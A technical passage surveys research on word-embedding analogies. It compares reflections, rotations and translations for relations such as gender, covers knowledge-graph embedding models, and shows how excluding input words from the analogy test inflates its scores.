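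In the dissertation's error analysis, the single mirror returned the input word every time it failed on word2vec. Geometry suggests why. If a pair's midpoint is on the mirror, but the difference between its words has length L and makes an angle θ with **a**, the reflection moves the first word by L cos θ and leaves it L sin θ from its partner. When θ is greater than 45 degrees, the reflected vector is closer to the input word than to the partner.

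Gender differences in trained embeddings are often that far from parallel. In Ishibashi's data, the average gender difference had a mean cosine of 0.39 with the individual differences, which corresponds to about 67 degrees. The mean cosine was 0.18 for plurals and 0.61 for capitals. The single mirror's accuracy rose in the same order, from 0.5% for plurals to 22.9% for gender and 44.0% for capitals.

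Poorly aligned differences also make the average offset less effective, because they partly cancel when averaged. The average gender offset was 1.17 units long, compared with 2.91 for the best offset from a single pair. Adding such a short offset to a word's vector tends to give a result that is still closer to that word than to any other.

### *Actor*, *actress* and mirrors that depend on the word

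*Actress* is always female, but *actor* is often neutral. Ishibashi and colleagues give this pair as a reason why one mirror can't be enough. Suppose the mirror is the vertical axis, *actress* is at (2, 3) and *actor*, being nearly neutral, is at (−0.5, 3). The image of *actor* is (0.5, 3), which is 1 unit from *actor* and 1.5 from *actress*, so rounding returns *actor*. The image of *actress* is (−2, 3), and the nearer of the two words is again *actor*. The reflection is still an exact involution on points, but the rounded map sends both words to *actor*.

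It is hard to call this a mistake, because English uses *actor* both as a neutral word and as the masculine partner of *actress*. The map should leave *actor* in place if it is neutral and swap it with *actress* if the two are partners. No involution, and so no reflection, can do both, because one that sends *actress* to *actor* must send *actor* back to *actress*.

Ishibashi and colleagues responded by having the network compute **a** and **c** from the input word's vector as well as from the relation, so that the mirror varies from word to word. If the network has learned a mirror between *hero* and *heroine*, it should produce a similar one for *actor*, whose vector resembles that of *hero*. The method turned *actor* into *actress*. It also changed "the woman got married when you were a boy" into "the man got married when you were a girl", while the single mirror left the sentence unchanged.

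With this improvement, the map is no longer guaranteed to be an involution, the property that motivated the method. *King* and *queen* may now get different mirrors, and reflecting a word in one and then the other may not return the original word. Ishibashi and colleagues acknowledge this, and they no longer required an involution in training. They plotted the mirrors' directions and found that the two words of a pair tend to have similar ones. This suggests that applying the map twice would approximately return many words, but they report no test of this.

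Any map can be written as a reflection if each word may have its own mirror. The mirror that sends a point **v** to another point **t** lies halfway between them, at right angles to **t** − **v**. The 41.7% therefore shows that a network can learn part of the gender swap from a few dozen pairs, but it is not evidence that gender is a reflection.

Building the network with mirrors seems useful, since the network without them changed almost every neutral word. The mirror networks made milder mistakes, such as turning *emperor* into *goddess* and *stepbrother* into *stepmother* in the dissertation.

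### A rotation that imitates an offset

Ethayarajh asked whether a matrix could replace the offset. An orthogonal matrix R preserves lengths and angles, so it can rotate or reflect the space about the origin but can't stretch it. If R(*king*) = *queen* and R(*man*) = *woman* held exactly, the vectors for *king* and *queen* would have to be the same length, and the dot product of *king* and *man* would have to equal that of *queen* and *woman*. A translation doesn't require either of these equalities. A general linear map A can also stretch the space.

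For each relation in the Google set, Ethayarajh added the average GloVe offset **b** to the vectors of 2,000 words drawn at random from the vocabulary. R was the orthogonal matrix that most closely mapped the original vectors to the shifted ones, and A was the linear map that did so most closely. Accuracy is the share of word pairs for which each map took the first word to the second.

| Relation | Orthogonal | Linear | Translation |
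|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of common countries | 0.957 | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| Capitals of the world | 0.922 | 0.966 | 0.966 |
| Currency | 0.300 | 0.467 | 0.267 |
| City and state | 0.529 | 0.897 | 0.926 |
| Family (gender) | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0.913 |
| Adjective to adverb | 0.438 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Opposites | 0.621 | 0.586 | 0.517 |
| Comparative | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.892 |
| Superlative | 0.912 | 0.882 | 0.912 |
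| Present participle | 0.909 | 0.939 | 0.848 |
| Nationality | 0.902 | 0.902 | 0.927 |
| Past tense | 0.600 | 0.650 | 0.625 |
| Plural nouns | 0.892 | 0.919 | 0.892 |
| Plural verbs | 0.900 | 0.733 | 0.800 |
| Average | 0.761 | 0.798 | 0.782 |

The three maps did equally well on gender. The orthogonal matrix fell furthest behind on cities and states. It did best on opposites, but the Google set has only 29 such pairs, so its lead over the translation is just three words.

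Ethayarajh concludes that orthogonal and linear maps can represent word relations as well as translations do. He fitted the matrices to random words and copies of them shifted by **b**, rather than to pairs such as *king* and *queen*, because most relations have fewer pairs than the vectors have entries. A matrix fitted directly to so few pairs could match them without generalizing to others. But a matrix fitted to shifted copies only approximates the offset that produced them, which limits what the conclusion can mean.

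For the linear map, the imitation is easy to write out. Putting the shifted vectors into the least-squares formula gives

A**x** = **x** + s(**x**) **b**,

where s(**x**) is a weighted sum of the entries of **x**, with the weights chosen to bring s as close to 1 as possible across the sampled words. The linear map therefore moves every word along **b** and varies only the distance. Its small lead over the translation must come from these varying distances.

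If the sampled vectors averaged to zero, the best weights would all be zero, and A and R would both be the identity. Both matrices therefore depend on the position of the origin, which does not affect a parallelogram.

The orthogonal matrix R has the same problem with repetition as the offset. The random words used to fit R could be of any gender, so R is fitted to shift female words by **b** too, and applying it to *queen* approximates adding **b** a second time. Ethayarajh tested each relation in only one direction, which doesn't reveal this problem.

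The translation scored high on family pairs, but the average GloVe offset in Ishibashi and colleagues' study got no gender words right, even with the direction supplied. The two studies used different word pairs, and only Ethayarajh tested on the pairs that went into the average. The most likely reason for the gap, though, is that Ishibashi and colleagues allowed the search to return the input word, which the standard analogy test forbids.

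### Symmetric relations in knowledge graphs

Research on knowledge graphs ran into the same problem with repetition. A knowledge graph is a collection of facts, each with a head, a relation and a tail, such as (*Paris*, capital of, *France*). *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data* (Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, 2013) proposed TransE, which learns a vector for each entity and an offset **r** for each relation so that, for every true fact, the head's vector **h** plus **r** is close to the tail's vector **t**.

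Marriage is symmetric, so if **h** is the spouse of **t**, then **t** is the spouse of **h**. Adding the same offset would have to take each spouse's vector to the other's, which is possible only if the offset is zero. TransE can therefore fit the relation exactly only by giving both spouses in each couple the same vector.

Sun, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *RotatE*, replaced the offset with a rotation. The entries of each vector are complex numbers, and a relation multiplies each entry hᵢ of the head vector by a number rᵢ of length one, which turns it by its own angle. The result, rᵢhᵢ, is the matching entry of the tail vector. As *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2025) explains, a symmetric relation must satisfy rᵢ² = 1. Every rᵢ is then 1 or −1, so each entry either stays in place or makes a half turn. This map is an involution but not a mirror reflection, because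 each half turn reverses two directions and a mirror reverses only one.

*Ultrahyperbolic Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2022) argues that reflections suit symmetric relations better than rotations. Applying a reflection twice returns the original vector wherever the mirror is, while applying a rotation twice does so only if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees.

Translations can be involutions in a space that wraps around. *Group Representation Theory for Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2019) describes TorusE, a model whose relations are translations on a torus, where each coordinate runs in a circle. Moving halfway round twice leads back to the start, like moving a 12-hour clock forward 6 hours twice. So the problem with a gender offset comes from using a translation in ordinary flat space.

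The same paper identifies a limitation of using groups. Some relations are transitive, such as "ancestor of", which holds from x to z whenever it holds from x to y and from y to z. If a group element g represents such a relation, applying it twice must equal applying it once. Only the identity satisfies gg = g, so every transitive relation would be represented by the identity, which moves nothing.

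Xu and Li (2019), in *Relation Embedding with Dihedral Group in Knowledge Graph*, represented relations using both rotations and reflections. Their model, DihEdral, splits each vector into pairs of numbers and applies one of the symmetries of a regular polygon to each pair. Six of a square's eight symmetries, all except the two quarter turns, are their own inverses.

When Xu and Li trained their model on WordNet, a database of English words and their relations, it mostly used the self-inverse operations for symmetric relations. It showed a clear tendency to use quarter turns for one-way relations only when they added reversed facts to the training data as false examples. Ordinary data contain only true facts, so they don't penalise a model for treating a one-way relation as symmetric.

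Reflections also allow the order of two relations to matter. A parent's spouse is usually another parent, while a spouse's parent is an in-law. Offsets give the same result in either order, so they can't represent this difference. Xu and Li list "opposite gender" and "profession" as a pair of relations whose order doesn't matter.

*SMART* (Amouzouvi, Song and colleagues, 2025) selects the type of map for each relation during training. Each relation starts with a translation, a rotation, a reflection and a scaling at equal weight. Training adjusts the weights, and the relation keeps the map with the highest one. On WordNet, "also see", "verb group" and "similar to", which are symmetric, kept a reflection in 100%, 98% and 90% of runs respectively. The one-way relations "hypernym" (from a word to a more general one) and "has part" always kept a rotation. No WordNet relation kept a translation.

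The pattern has exceptions. "Derivationally related" is symmetric but always ended up with a rotation, which could still represent it as a half turn. "Instance hypernym", which links a particular thing to its class, is one-way but ended up with a reflection in 80% of runs. The absence of translations may be partly due to the method. On a graph of company ownership, TransE scored slightly higher than SMART in 32 dimensions, yet SMART gave almost no weight to translation. Amouzouvi and colleagues say the architecture prevented SMART from falling back on translation. *Low-Dimensional Hyperbolic Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2020) reports a similar pattern on another graph, with reflections doing particularly well on symmetric relations and rotations suiting antisymmetric ones.

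Kim and Kim (2026), in *Pattern Over-Generalization of Knowledge Graph Embedding*, criticise a rigidity that all these maps share. In RotatE, if a relation maps one entity exactly to another and back, and the first entity has no zero entries, then every rᵢ² must be 1. A single such pair therefore makes the relation symmetric for every entity in the graph. Kim and Kim show the same effect for chains of relations. In a film database, a few cases can force a model to follow the rule that if the writer of one film acted in another, the other film is its prequel.

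Their remedy is a full matrix for each relation. If such a matrix L satisfies L²**h** = **h** for one word, L² may still move words outside the line through **h**. In d dimensions, L² must fix d linearly independent words before it is guaranteed to be the identity, or d + 1 affinely independent words if the map also includes a translation. The 53 gender pairs of Ishibashi and colleagues contain at most 106 different words, too few to guarantee a swap across a 300-dimensional space.

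In Kim and Kim's test on film relations, the average score for true conclusions with the remedy was 0.869 times that for false ones, compared with 0.927 for TransE and 0.921 for RotatE. A ratio of 1 would mean that true and false conclusions scored the same on average, so the remedy helps only modestly.

In practice, TransE often performs well despite its defect. *3D Rotation and Translation for Hyperbolic Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2023) found that TransE and RotatE ranked the right answer in the top ten about as often as more elaborate models did on "verb group" and "similar to". This is probably because an offset near zero pulls related words close enough together that a word's partner is among its nearest neighbours.

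Ishibashi found that a version of TransE with separate matrices for heads and tails never ranked the correct gender partner first on word2vec vectors, though the partner was among the top three for 75% of the words.

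## What happens when the input words are allowed as answers

Success with a gender offset depends heavily on the standard analogy test's rule against giving the input words a, a* and b as answers. The version without this rule is called the open test.

Allowing the input words as answers matters more when the offset is treated as a group action. Suppose the word nearest to *king* + *woman* − *man* is *king*, so rounding sends *king* to itself. If the same happens to every word, the rounded map is the identity, and "make it female" does nothing. If *king* is excluded, the nearest remaining word becomes the answer, however little the offset contributes, and the test counts a success if that word is *queen*.

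Linzen concedes that a person solving the analogy would also rule out the three given words. Excluding them makes sense for getting right answers, but it makes it harder to learn how the words are arranged in space.

Excluding the input words also makes some true analogies unsolvable. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, give the example *silver* : *gold* :: *bronze* : *silver*, where the answer is the first input word. Any two neighbouring steps of a sequence have the same problem. For example, the correct answer to "April is to May as March is to what?" is April, which the rule excludes.

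### Linzen's baselines

Linzen ran the open test on the Google set with skip-gram vectors. The nearest word to b + a* − a was b for 93% of the questions and a* for 5%, which leaves 2% for the rest of the vocabulary. With the bar in place, the same method scored 60%. To find out how much of that the offset had earned, Linzen compared it with three rules that misuse the offset or leave it out:

- return the nearest neighbour of b;
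- ignore a, and return the word with the highest cosine with a* + b;
- go the wrong way, and return the word nearest to b − (a* − a).

All three still exclude the input words as answers. The table gives the average percent accuracy of the first two for vectors trained with windows of two, five and ten words on either side.

| Window | Full method | Ignore a | Nearest neighbour of b |
|---|---|---|---|
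| 2 words | 53 | 12 | 11 |
| 5 words | 60 | 31 | 24 |
| 10 words | 58 | 32 | 25 |

With a five-word window, two fifths of the accuracy remains without any offset. The two-word window had the lowest score on the standard test but the largest lead over the baselines, so its vectors give the best evidence for consistent offsets.

In the extreme case, plurals, the nearest neighbour of the singular was the right plural 70% of the time, and subtracting the offset instead of adding it still gave the right answer 45% of the time. An offset that led from *banana* to *bananas* both when added and when subtracted would have to be zero. The baselines did poorly on superlatives, and the full method beat them in every relation, so the offset does contribute something.

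Linzen also asked each question backwards. Accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average, although a parallelogram works equally well in both directions. It fell from 69% to 17% for cities and states, which is unsurprising because a state has many cities, but it also fell from 90% to 53% for the capitals of common countries, where each country has one capital. The changes correlated with those of the nearest-neighbour rule (0.72), so they probably reflect how many other words lie close to the words in the question.

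Linzen recommended that researchers report these baselines alongside analogy scores. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) includes the nearest-neighbour rule among its methods, and *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) still lists the return of input words as a problem with the offset method.

### Why b usually wins

One explanation for why the test returns b is that the offset is too short to move b to another word. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, ran the open test on BATS, mostly got b, and concluded that the offset typically has a very small effect. Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, found that 99% of the input words returned on the Google set were b, and reasoned that a and a* are often so close together that they cancel out.

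Louis Fournier, Emmanuel Dupoux and Ewan Dunbar reject this explanation in *Analogies minus analogy test* because offsets of one relation have similar lengths. If the offset from b to b* is long enough to cover the distance, the offset from a to a* should be too. A little algebra shows that the direction matters instead.

Write oₐ for a* − a and o_b for b* − b, and let all word vectors have length one. The cosine of any word with the point b + oₐ is their dot product divided by the length of b + oₐ. That length is the same for every candidate, so comparing dot products is enough. Since b* = b + o_b, the right answer gets

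(b + oₐ) · b* = b · b* + oₐ · o_b + oₐ · b.

The first term is the within-pair similarity, which would be just as large if the two words were close for some unrelated reason. The second is the similarity of the two offsets, which the test is meant to measure. The third depends on the starting word and the example pair but not on b*. On word2vec vectors and BATS, Fournier and colleagues found that the first term was large and that the second was always positive on average but almost always smaller than the first.

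The starting word b gets

(b + oₐ) · b = 1 + oₐ · b.

The last term is the same in both scores and cancels. So b beats b* whenever

oₐ · o_b < 1 − b · b*.

For b* to score higher than b, the offsets have to be similar enough to make up for the distance between b and b*. The right side of the condition equals half the squared length of o_b. If the two offsets are equally long, b scores higher than b* when their cosine is below one half, which means they are more than 60 degrees apart.

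Typical offset similarities are well below what the right answer needs to rank above b. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, measured an average cosine of 0.62 between the two words of a pair in the Google set. An offset between two such words has length 0.87, nearly as long as the word vectors. The right answer then needs an offset similarity of at least 0.38 to rank above b. In the word2vec vectors that Fournier and colleagues tested, offsets for grammatical forms had an average cosine of about 0.30, or 73 degrees. With lengths of 0.87, that gives an offset similarity of 0.22, so b ranks above the right answer.

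The same algebra applies to a*, the other input word that turns up as an answer. Its score is 1 + a* · b − a · a*, while the score of b is 1 + a* · b − a · b. So a* beats b when a is more similar to b than to a*. How often this happens seems to depend on the vectors and the questions. Rogers and colleagues got a* for fewer than 30% of the derivational and encyclopedic questions in BATS, but Nissim and colleagues report that a* came up more often than b on the Google set.

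### How far the scores fall

Fournier and colleagues ran both versions of the test on six sets of vectors. Two of them, dict2vec and Numberbatch, use knowledge from outside plain text. Two others are the fixed token vectors of the language models BERT and GPT-2. Each cell gives the percent accuracy on BATS, first with the input words excluded as answers and then with them allowed.

| Vectors | Inflectional | Derivational | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
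|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.6 → 9.9 | 15.8 → 0.5 | 19.8 → 20.3 | 6.3 → 0.6 |
| GloVe | 64.5 → 22.4 | 16.7 → 2.2 | 28.1 → 12.2 | 8.0 → 0.8 |
| dict2vec | 50.3 → 0.1 | 12.7 → 0.0 | 16.2 → 5.0 | 3.0 → 0.6 |
| Numberbatch | 36.0 → 22.6 | 6.0 → 2.9 | 5.6 → 6.6 | 0.4 → 0.6 |
| BERT | 56.8 → 1.8 | 28.8 → 22.9 | 4.1 → 7.3 | 0.2 → 1.5 |
| GPT-2 | 11.9 → 1.9 | 35.9 → 24.8 | 1.4 → 5.0 | 0.3 → 1.1 |

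Allowing the input words as answers reduces accuracy most on inflection questions, the most prominent part of the standard test. Word2vec's accuracy on these questions falls from more than two thirds to a tenth.

The results on the Google set are similar. Abe and colleagues reported a fall from 73.59% to 20.64% for word2vec, but the size of the fall varied greatly between relations.

| Relation | With the bar (%) | Open test (%) |
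|---|---|---|
| Nationality adjectives | 89.9 | 73.8 |
| Capitals of common countries | 83.2 | 44.5 |
| Gender (family) | 84.6 | 32.6 |
| Capitals of the world | 79.1 | 25.8 |
| Comparatives | 90.8 | 24.7 |
| Past tense | 66.0 | 8.6 |
| Plural nouns | 89.9 | 4.7 |
| Opposites | 42.7 | 1.7 |

Plurals and nationality adjectives score about the same when the input words are excluded as answers, but nationality adjectives score 69 points higher when they are allowed. For nationality adjectives (*Albania* : *Albanian*), adding the offset and rounding to the nearest word nearly works as a map from country names to their adjectives. The gender offset reaches the right word about a third of the time. For plurals, the map is close to the identity, returning most words unchanged.

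More detailed vectors don't necessarily help. Schluter tested GloVe vectors of three sizes on the Google set:

| Entries per vector | With the bar (%) | Open test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46.2 | 30.4 |
| 100 | 63.2 | 33.5 |
| 300 | 71.9 | 19.4 |

Someone choosing among these vectors by the standard test would pick the ones on which the bare translation works worst. Schluter also objects to scaling every vector to length one before testing, because it distorts their original arrangement. Without this scaling, the accuracy of the 300-dimensional vectors fell to 65.3% when the input words were excluded as answers but rose to 25.9% when they were allowed.

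Nissim and colleagues found a similar drop in accuracy on the Google set, from 74% to 21%. They also tried 3CosMul, a rule by Levy and Goldberg that multiplies and divides the similarities instead of adding and subtracting them. Its accuracy fell only from 75% to 47%. But 3CosMul never computes a point to round to the nearest word, so its better score doesn't support the idea that the relation is a translation.

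### Answers that several pairs share

Word2vec's encyclopedic score on BATS rose slightly, from 19.8% with the bar to 20.3% without it. A likely reason is that several pairs can share one answer. Rogers and colleagues give the question *snow* : *white* :: *sugar* : *white*, which the bar makes unsolvable because *white* is a*. They noticed the effect because accuracy rose as a* and b* became more similar, then dropped when their similarity reached 0.9, a range that includes pairs for which a* and b* are the same word. In a copy of BATS on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, *plato* and *marx* are both paired with *philosopher*, and *depp* and *schwarzenegger* with *actor*.

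Abe and colleagues report scores for individual relations, which can be used to check this explanation. They tested word2vec on about a fifth of the BATS pairs. The table shows the number of correct answers.

| Relation | Questions | With the bar | Open test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female | 90 | 43 | 6 |
| Country and capital | 56 | 18 | 0 |
| Thing and colour | 90 | 12 | 10 |
| Animal and young | 90 | 5 | 4 |
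| Animal and sound | 90 | 3 | 3 |
| Animal and shelter | 90 | 2 | 12 |
| City and county | 20 | 0 | 6 |
| Person and occupation | 30 | 0 | 5 |
| Country and language | 56 | 0 | 4 |
| Person and nationality | 20 | 0 | 2 |

The open test adds only the three input words as candidates, so any answer that is right there but wrong in the standard test must be an input word. All 17 correct answers in the last four rows are input words, as are at least 10 of the 12 for shelters. The input word is almost certainly a*, since a person's name is not a correct answer for their occupation.

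Scores on capitals and gender, where pairs rarely share an answer, collapse as they do on inflection. If every relation counts equally, the gains and losses nearly cancel, and the average goes from 10.4% to 10.3%. Shared answers therefore explain why the encyclopedic score holds steady, though this check used few questions. How closely the gains and losses cancel also depends on the vectors, and for GloVe and dict2vec the losses were clearly larger than the gains.

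These gains don't show that the offset works, because the method has returned a*, a word from the question. It could do so for any b that is similar enough to a, whether or not a* is the right answer. A group action also couldn't represent these relations, because a map that sends both *plato* and *marx* to *philosopher* has no inverse.

### *Apples* and *doctor*

Excluding the input words can also make one relation's offset look like another's. Zhang and colleagues asked word2vec "*man* is to *apple* as *woman* is to what?" and the top answer was *apples*. The computed point is *apple* + *woman* − *man*, so the offset meant to make a word female appears to have made it plural.

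They repeated the question with 550 word pairs from the Google set that have nothing to do with gender, putting the first word of each pair in place of *apple*. The answer was the second word of the pair 22% of the time overall and 76% of the time for plurals. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how close *man* and *woman* are: they have a cosine of 0.77 and are each other's nearest neighbours. As *woman* approaches *man*, the computed point approaches *apple*. This argument is exact only in the limit, and the offset between *man* and *woman* still has length 0.68, but the offset doesn't need to be short. If it points in a direction unrelated to plurals, *apple* remains the closest word to the computed point, and excluding *apple* makes its nearest neighbour the answer.

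In Abe and colleagues' test, word2vec scored 89.9% on plurals with the plural offset, only about 14 points more than it scored by accident with the gender offset. Accidental success accounts for much less of the score over the whole set, where word2vec scored 22% with mismatched offsets and 73.6% with matching ones.

The results of analogies about jobs also depend on whether input words are allowed as answers. Writers inside and outside the field have cited "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse" as evidence that embeddings carry gender stereotypes. When Nissim and colleagues tested this analogy on word2vec with input words excluded, *man* and *woman* gave *gynecologist*, while *he* and *she* gave *nurse*. With *computer programmer* in place of *doctor*, *man* and *woman* gave *homemaker*. When input words were allowed, the three answers were *doctor*, *doctor* and *computer programmer*.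 Because the standard test excludes input words, it could not have returned *doctor*, arguably the unbiased answer, for any arrangement of the vectors.

A gender swap should leave neutral words in place, so it should return *doctor* for *doctor*. But getting *doctor* back doesn't show that the vectors treat it as neutral, since Nissim and colleagues also give *man* : *king* :: *woman* : *king* as a typical result of the open test. The open test doesn't always return an input word, since *man* : *doctor* :: *dog* led to *veterinarian*. Nissim and colleagues argue that embeddings encode human biases but that analogies are a poor way to detect them.

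### Whether the regularity is missing or just the test is bad

Rogers and colleagues doubt that the offsets are regular. They tried to get from *marry* to *remarry* using ten different example pairs, with the input words excluded as answers. Only *apply* : *reapply* worked. The other nine pairs gave *marries* three times, *marrying* three times, and *fiancée*, *betrothed* and *eloped* once each. Only the example pair changed between questions, so the pairs' offsets must differ. Rogers and colleagues also found that success depends on how close the answer, b*, is to b. In nearly 40% of the questions solved, b* was among the ten nearest neighbours of b.

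Schluter argues that there was never much reason to expect parallelograms. Training places similar words together, so *Dane*, *Frenchman* and *Spaniard* form one group and *Danish*, *French* and *Spanish* another. Swapping the vectors of *Dane* and *Frenchman* would leave both groups as tight as before, but *Danish* : *Dane* :: *French* : *Frenchman* would no longer hold. Grouping alone therefore doesn't produce analogies, but this doesn't show that they are accidents, because word2vec also fits each word's vector to how often that word occurs near each of its neighbours. *Dane* presumably occurs near *Copenhagen* more often than *Frenchman* does, so the swap would make that fit worse.

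There is also direct evidence that the vectors hold information the offset method misses. Rogers and colleagues tested LRCos, a method that learns from examples such as *sister*, *wife* and *woman* what words in the target class have in common, then looks for the member of that class closest to *king*. It was much more accurate than the offset method on BATS, and just as accurate when the input words were allowed as answers. But because LRCos finds *queen* by its class and its closeness to *king*, this result gives little support to the idea that word relations act as translations.

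Fournier and colleagues reply that critics have often conflated the claim that the analogy test is flawed with the claim that the offsets encode nothing, and they accept only the first. The 60-degree threshold exists because b competes with b* as an answer, and a regularity in language need not be strong enough for b* to win. In 300 dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly at right angles. When Zhang and colleagues compared the offsets of randomly chosen words, the cosines averaged 0.00 with a standard deviation of 0.09. For ten gender pairs, such as *she* and *he* or *daughter* and *son*, the average was 0.5, which is right at the threshold, where b and b* tie, and more than five standard deviations from chance.

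A high cosine could still arise just because the female words lie in one region and the male words in another. Mismatched pairs would then score as high as matched ones. Fournier and colleagues therefore compared real pairs with shuffled ones, a measure they call pairing consistency, and the real pairs scored higher. Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, still describe the encoding as weak, since the offset from *jump* to *jumped* points in a similar but not identical direction to the one from *walk* to *walked*.

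## Which relations have a consistent offset

As with gender, the offsets from countries to their capitals can look parallel just because countries and capitals lie in different regions. The offset from *France* to *Tokyo* would then also point in roughly the same direction. The relation gives a map on words only if every country has the same offset to its own capital, because the map must take *France* to *Paris*, not just any capital.

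In an invented example, *France*, *Italy* and *Japan* are at (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 3), and *Paris*, *Rome* and *Tokyo* are at (5, 0), (5, 1) and (5, 3). Every offset from country to capital is (4, 0), so the pairwise cosines between offsets are all 1. If the capitals are shuffled so that *France* is paired with *Rome*, *Italy* with *Tokyo* and *Japan* with *Paris*, the offsets become (4, 1), (4, 2) and (4, −3). Their pairwise cosines are 0.98, 0.63 and 0.45, which still average 0.69 although every pair is wrong.

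If we keep the same points but swap the capitals' names, so that *Paris* is at (5, 1), *Rome* at (5, 3) and *Tokyo* at (5, 0), the correct pairs have the offsets that the shuffled pairs had before, with an average cosine of 0.69. Adding the average offset, (4, 0), takes *France* to *Tokyo*, *Italy* to *Paris* and *Japan* to *Rome*, even though the cosine looks like good evidence for a "capital" direction.

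### One score for direction and one for matching

*Analogies minus analogy test* uses one score for how parallel the offsets are and another for how well they match the words. For the offset concentration score, or OCS, scale the offset of each of the N pairs to length one, call the results **o**₁, …, **o**_N, and average their dot products:

OCS = (1 / N(N − 1)) Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} **o**ᵢ · **o**ⱼ.

The average cosine between the offsets of two different pairs is 1 for the original six points and 0.69 after the names change.

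The pairing consistency score (PCS) compares the real pairs with shuffled ones. Each shuffle keeps the start words and reorders the end words, avoiding true pairs, to produce a new list of cosines. The score for one shuffle is the probability that a cosine drawn at random from the real list is higher than one drawn from the shuffled list, with a tie counting as half. This is the area under the ROC curve. The PCS is the average over 50 shuffles. A score of 1 means that the real cosines are always higher, 0.5 is chance, and a score below 0.5 means that the shuffled offsets are more parallel than the real ones.

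Three pairs can be shuffled in only two ways that break up every pair. With the original names, the real cosines are all 1 and higher than every cosine in both shuffles, so the PCS is 1. With the exchanged names, one shuffle restores the exact parallelograms, so its cosines are all higher than the real ones and the score for that shuffle is 0. The other shuffle has the same three cosines as the real pairs, which gives a score of 0.5. The PCS is therefore (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25, well below chance, while the OCS is still 0.69.

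Neither score depends on the lengths of the difference vectors. The invented gender pairs that fitted a reflection but no single offset, with differences of (2, 0), (6, 0) and (4, 0), would score 1 on both. High scores are therefore equally compatible with a reflection and a translation.

### Results for word2vec

Fournier and colleagues computed both scores for the forty relations in BATS, using word2vec vectors trained on Google News. They also built artificial relations to measure how concentrated the offsets are when the words are not properly matched. Some kept a relation's words but randomly changed which were paired. Others paired the start words of one relation with the end words of another, such as singular nouns with past-tense verbs. The two relations were either of the same broad type or of different types.

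| Relation type | PCS, real pairs | OCS, real pairs | OCS, shuffled | OCS, mismatched within type | OCS, mismatched across types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | .851 | .295 | .111 | .147 | .175 |
| Derivational | .679 | .156 | .088 | .120 | .173 |
| Encyclopedic | .559 | .198 | .170 | .260 | .223 |
| Lexicographic | .539 | .031 | .015 | .093 | .134 |

Every artificial relation had a PCS within .001 of one half, as expected. Among the real relations, grammatical forms stand out, with a real cosine exceeding a shuffled one about 85% of the time. For facts about the world, the figure is 56%, not much above the 50% expected by chance.

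Encyclopedic relations are the most likely to mislead. Their offsets are more concentrated than those of derivational relations but match words less consistently. Shuffling preserves 86% of their concentration, compared with 38% for inflection. When Fournier and colleagues replaced the start words with random words, the offsets to the encyclopedic end words were slightly more parallel (.204) than the real offsets. When both ends were random, the concentration was .000, so the parallelism must come from the end words lying close together.

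Mismatched relations can have more consistent offsets than real ones. Fournier and colleagues suggest this may happen because mismatched categories lie further apart, which narrows the angles between the offsets. In the six-point example, moving the capitals from 4 to 10 units away from the countries raises the average cosine of the shuffled offsets from 0.69 to 0.93 without matching any country better to its capital.

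How well can one shared direction serve a whole relation? Fournier and colleagues show that the average cosine between N offsets and their mean direction is

√(1/N + OCS × (N − 1)/N).

In a relation with fifty pairs and a concentration of .295, a typical offset has a cosine of 0.56 with the mean offset, an angle of about 56 degrees. At a concentration of .031, the cosine is 0.22, or about 77 degrees. Even fifty unrelated offsets would have a typical cosine of 0.14 with their mean, because each one contributes to it. Inflectional offsets therefore share a common direction, but much of a typical offset is specific to its word pair.

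### Other embeddings

The pairing consistency scores of the other five sets of vectors mostly follow the same order.

| Vectors | Inflectional | Derivational | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | .851 | .679 | .559 | .539 |
| GloVe | .860 | .710 | .623 | .550 |
| dict2vec | .700 | .630 | .628 | .534 |
| Numberbatch | .924 | .805 | .674 | .552 |
| BERT tokens | .821 | .632 | .569 | .517 |
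| GPT-2 tokens | .651 | .732 | .513 | .508 |

Numberbatch, which draws on a hand-built knowledge graph, ranks first in every column, meaning its offsets match words most regularly. But it did much worse than word2vec on the standard analogy test, so anyone choosing vectors by that test would have rejected it.

GPT-2 is the exception to the order, since its derivational offsets are more consistent than its inflectional ones. Dict2vec's inflectional offsets show a weak but real regularity. Their concentration is only .099, or about 84 degrees apart on average, but the correct pairs score higher than the shuffled ones 70% of the time. No set of vectors scores above .552 on lexicographic relations such as synonyms, opposites and parts.

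### Differences within a type

Averages over ten relations hide differences between them. Gladkova and colleagues reported the standard test's accuracy for each BATS relation separately. They used GloVe vectors and vectors made by compressing a matrix of PMI values with singular value decomposition (SVD). The table shows the results for SVD vectors with 1,000 entries and a window of three words.

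| Type | Average (%) | Best relation (%) | Worst relation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | 45 | *student* : *students* and *follow* : *following* (71) | *following* : *follows* (20) |
| Derivational | 10 | *create* : *recreate* (24) | *life* : *lifeless* (0) |
| Encyclopedic | 20 | *Athens* : *Greece* (77) | *fox* : *den* (0) |
| Lexicographic | 11 | *up* : *down* (33) | *player* : *team* (0) |

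Capitals did better than any grammatical relation and accounted for two fifths of the encyclopedic successes. Without them, the encyclopedic average falls to 13%. Gender pairs such as *actor* : *actress* scored 25%, the past tense of the infinitive 32%, and gradable opposites such as *clean* : *dirty* 19%. The claim that encyclopedic relations have inconsistent offsets therefore describes an average of very different relations, and the low average PCS for that type doesn't show whether capitals have a consistent offset.

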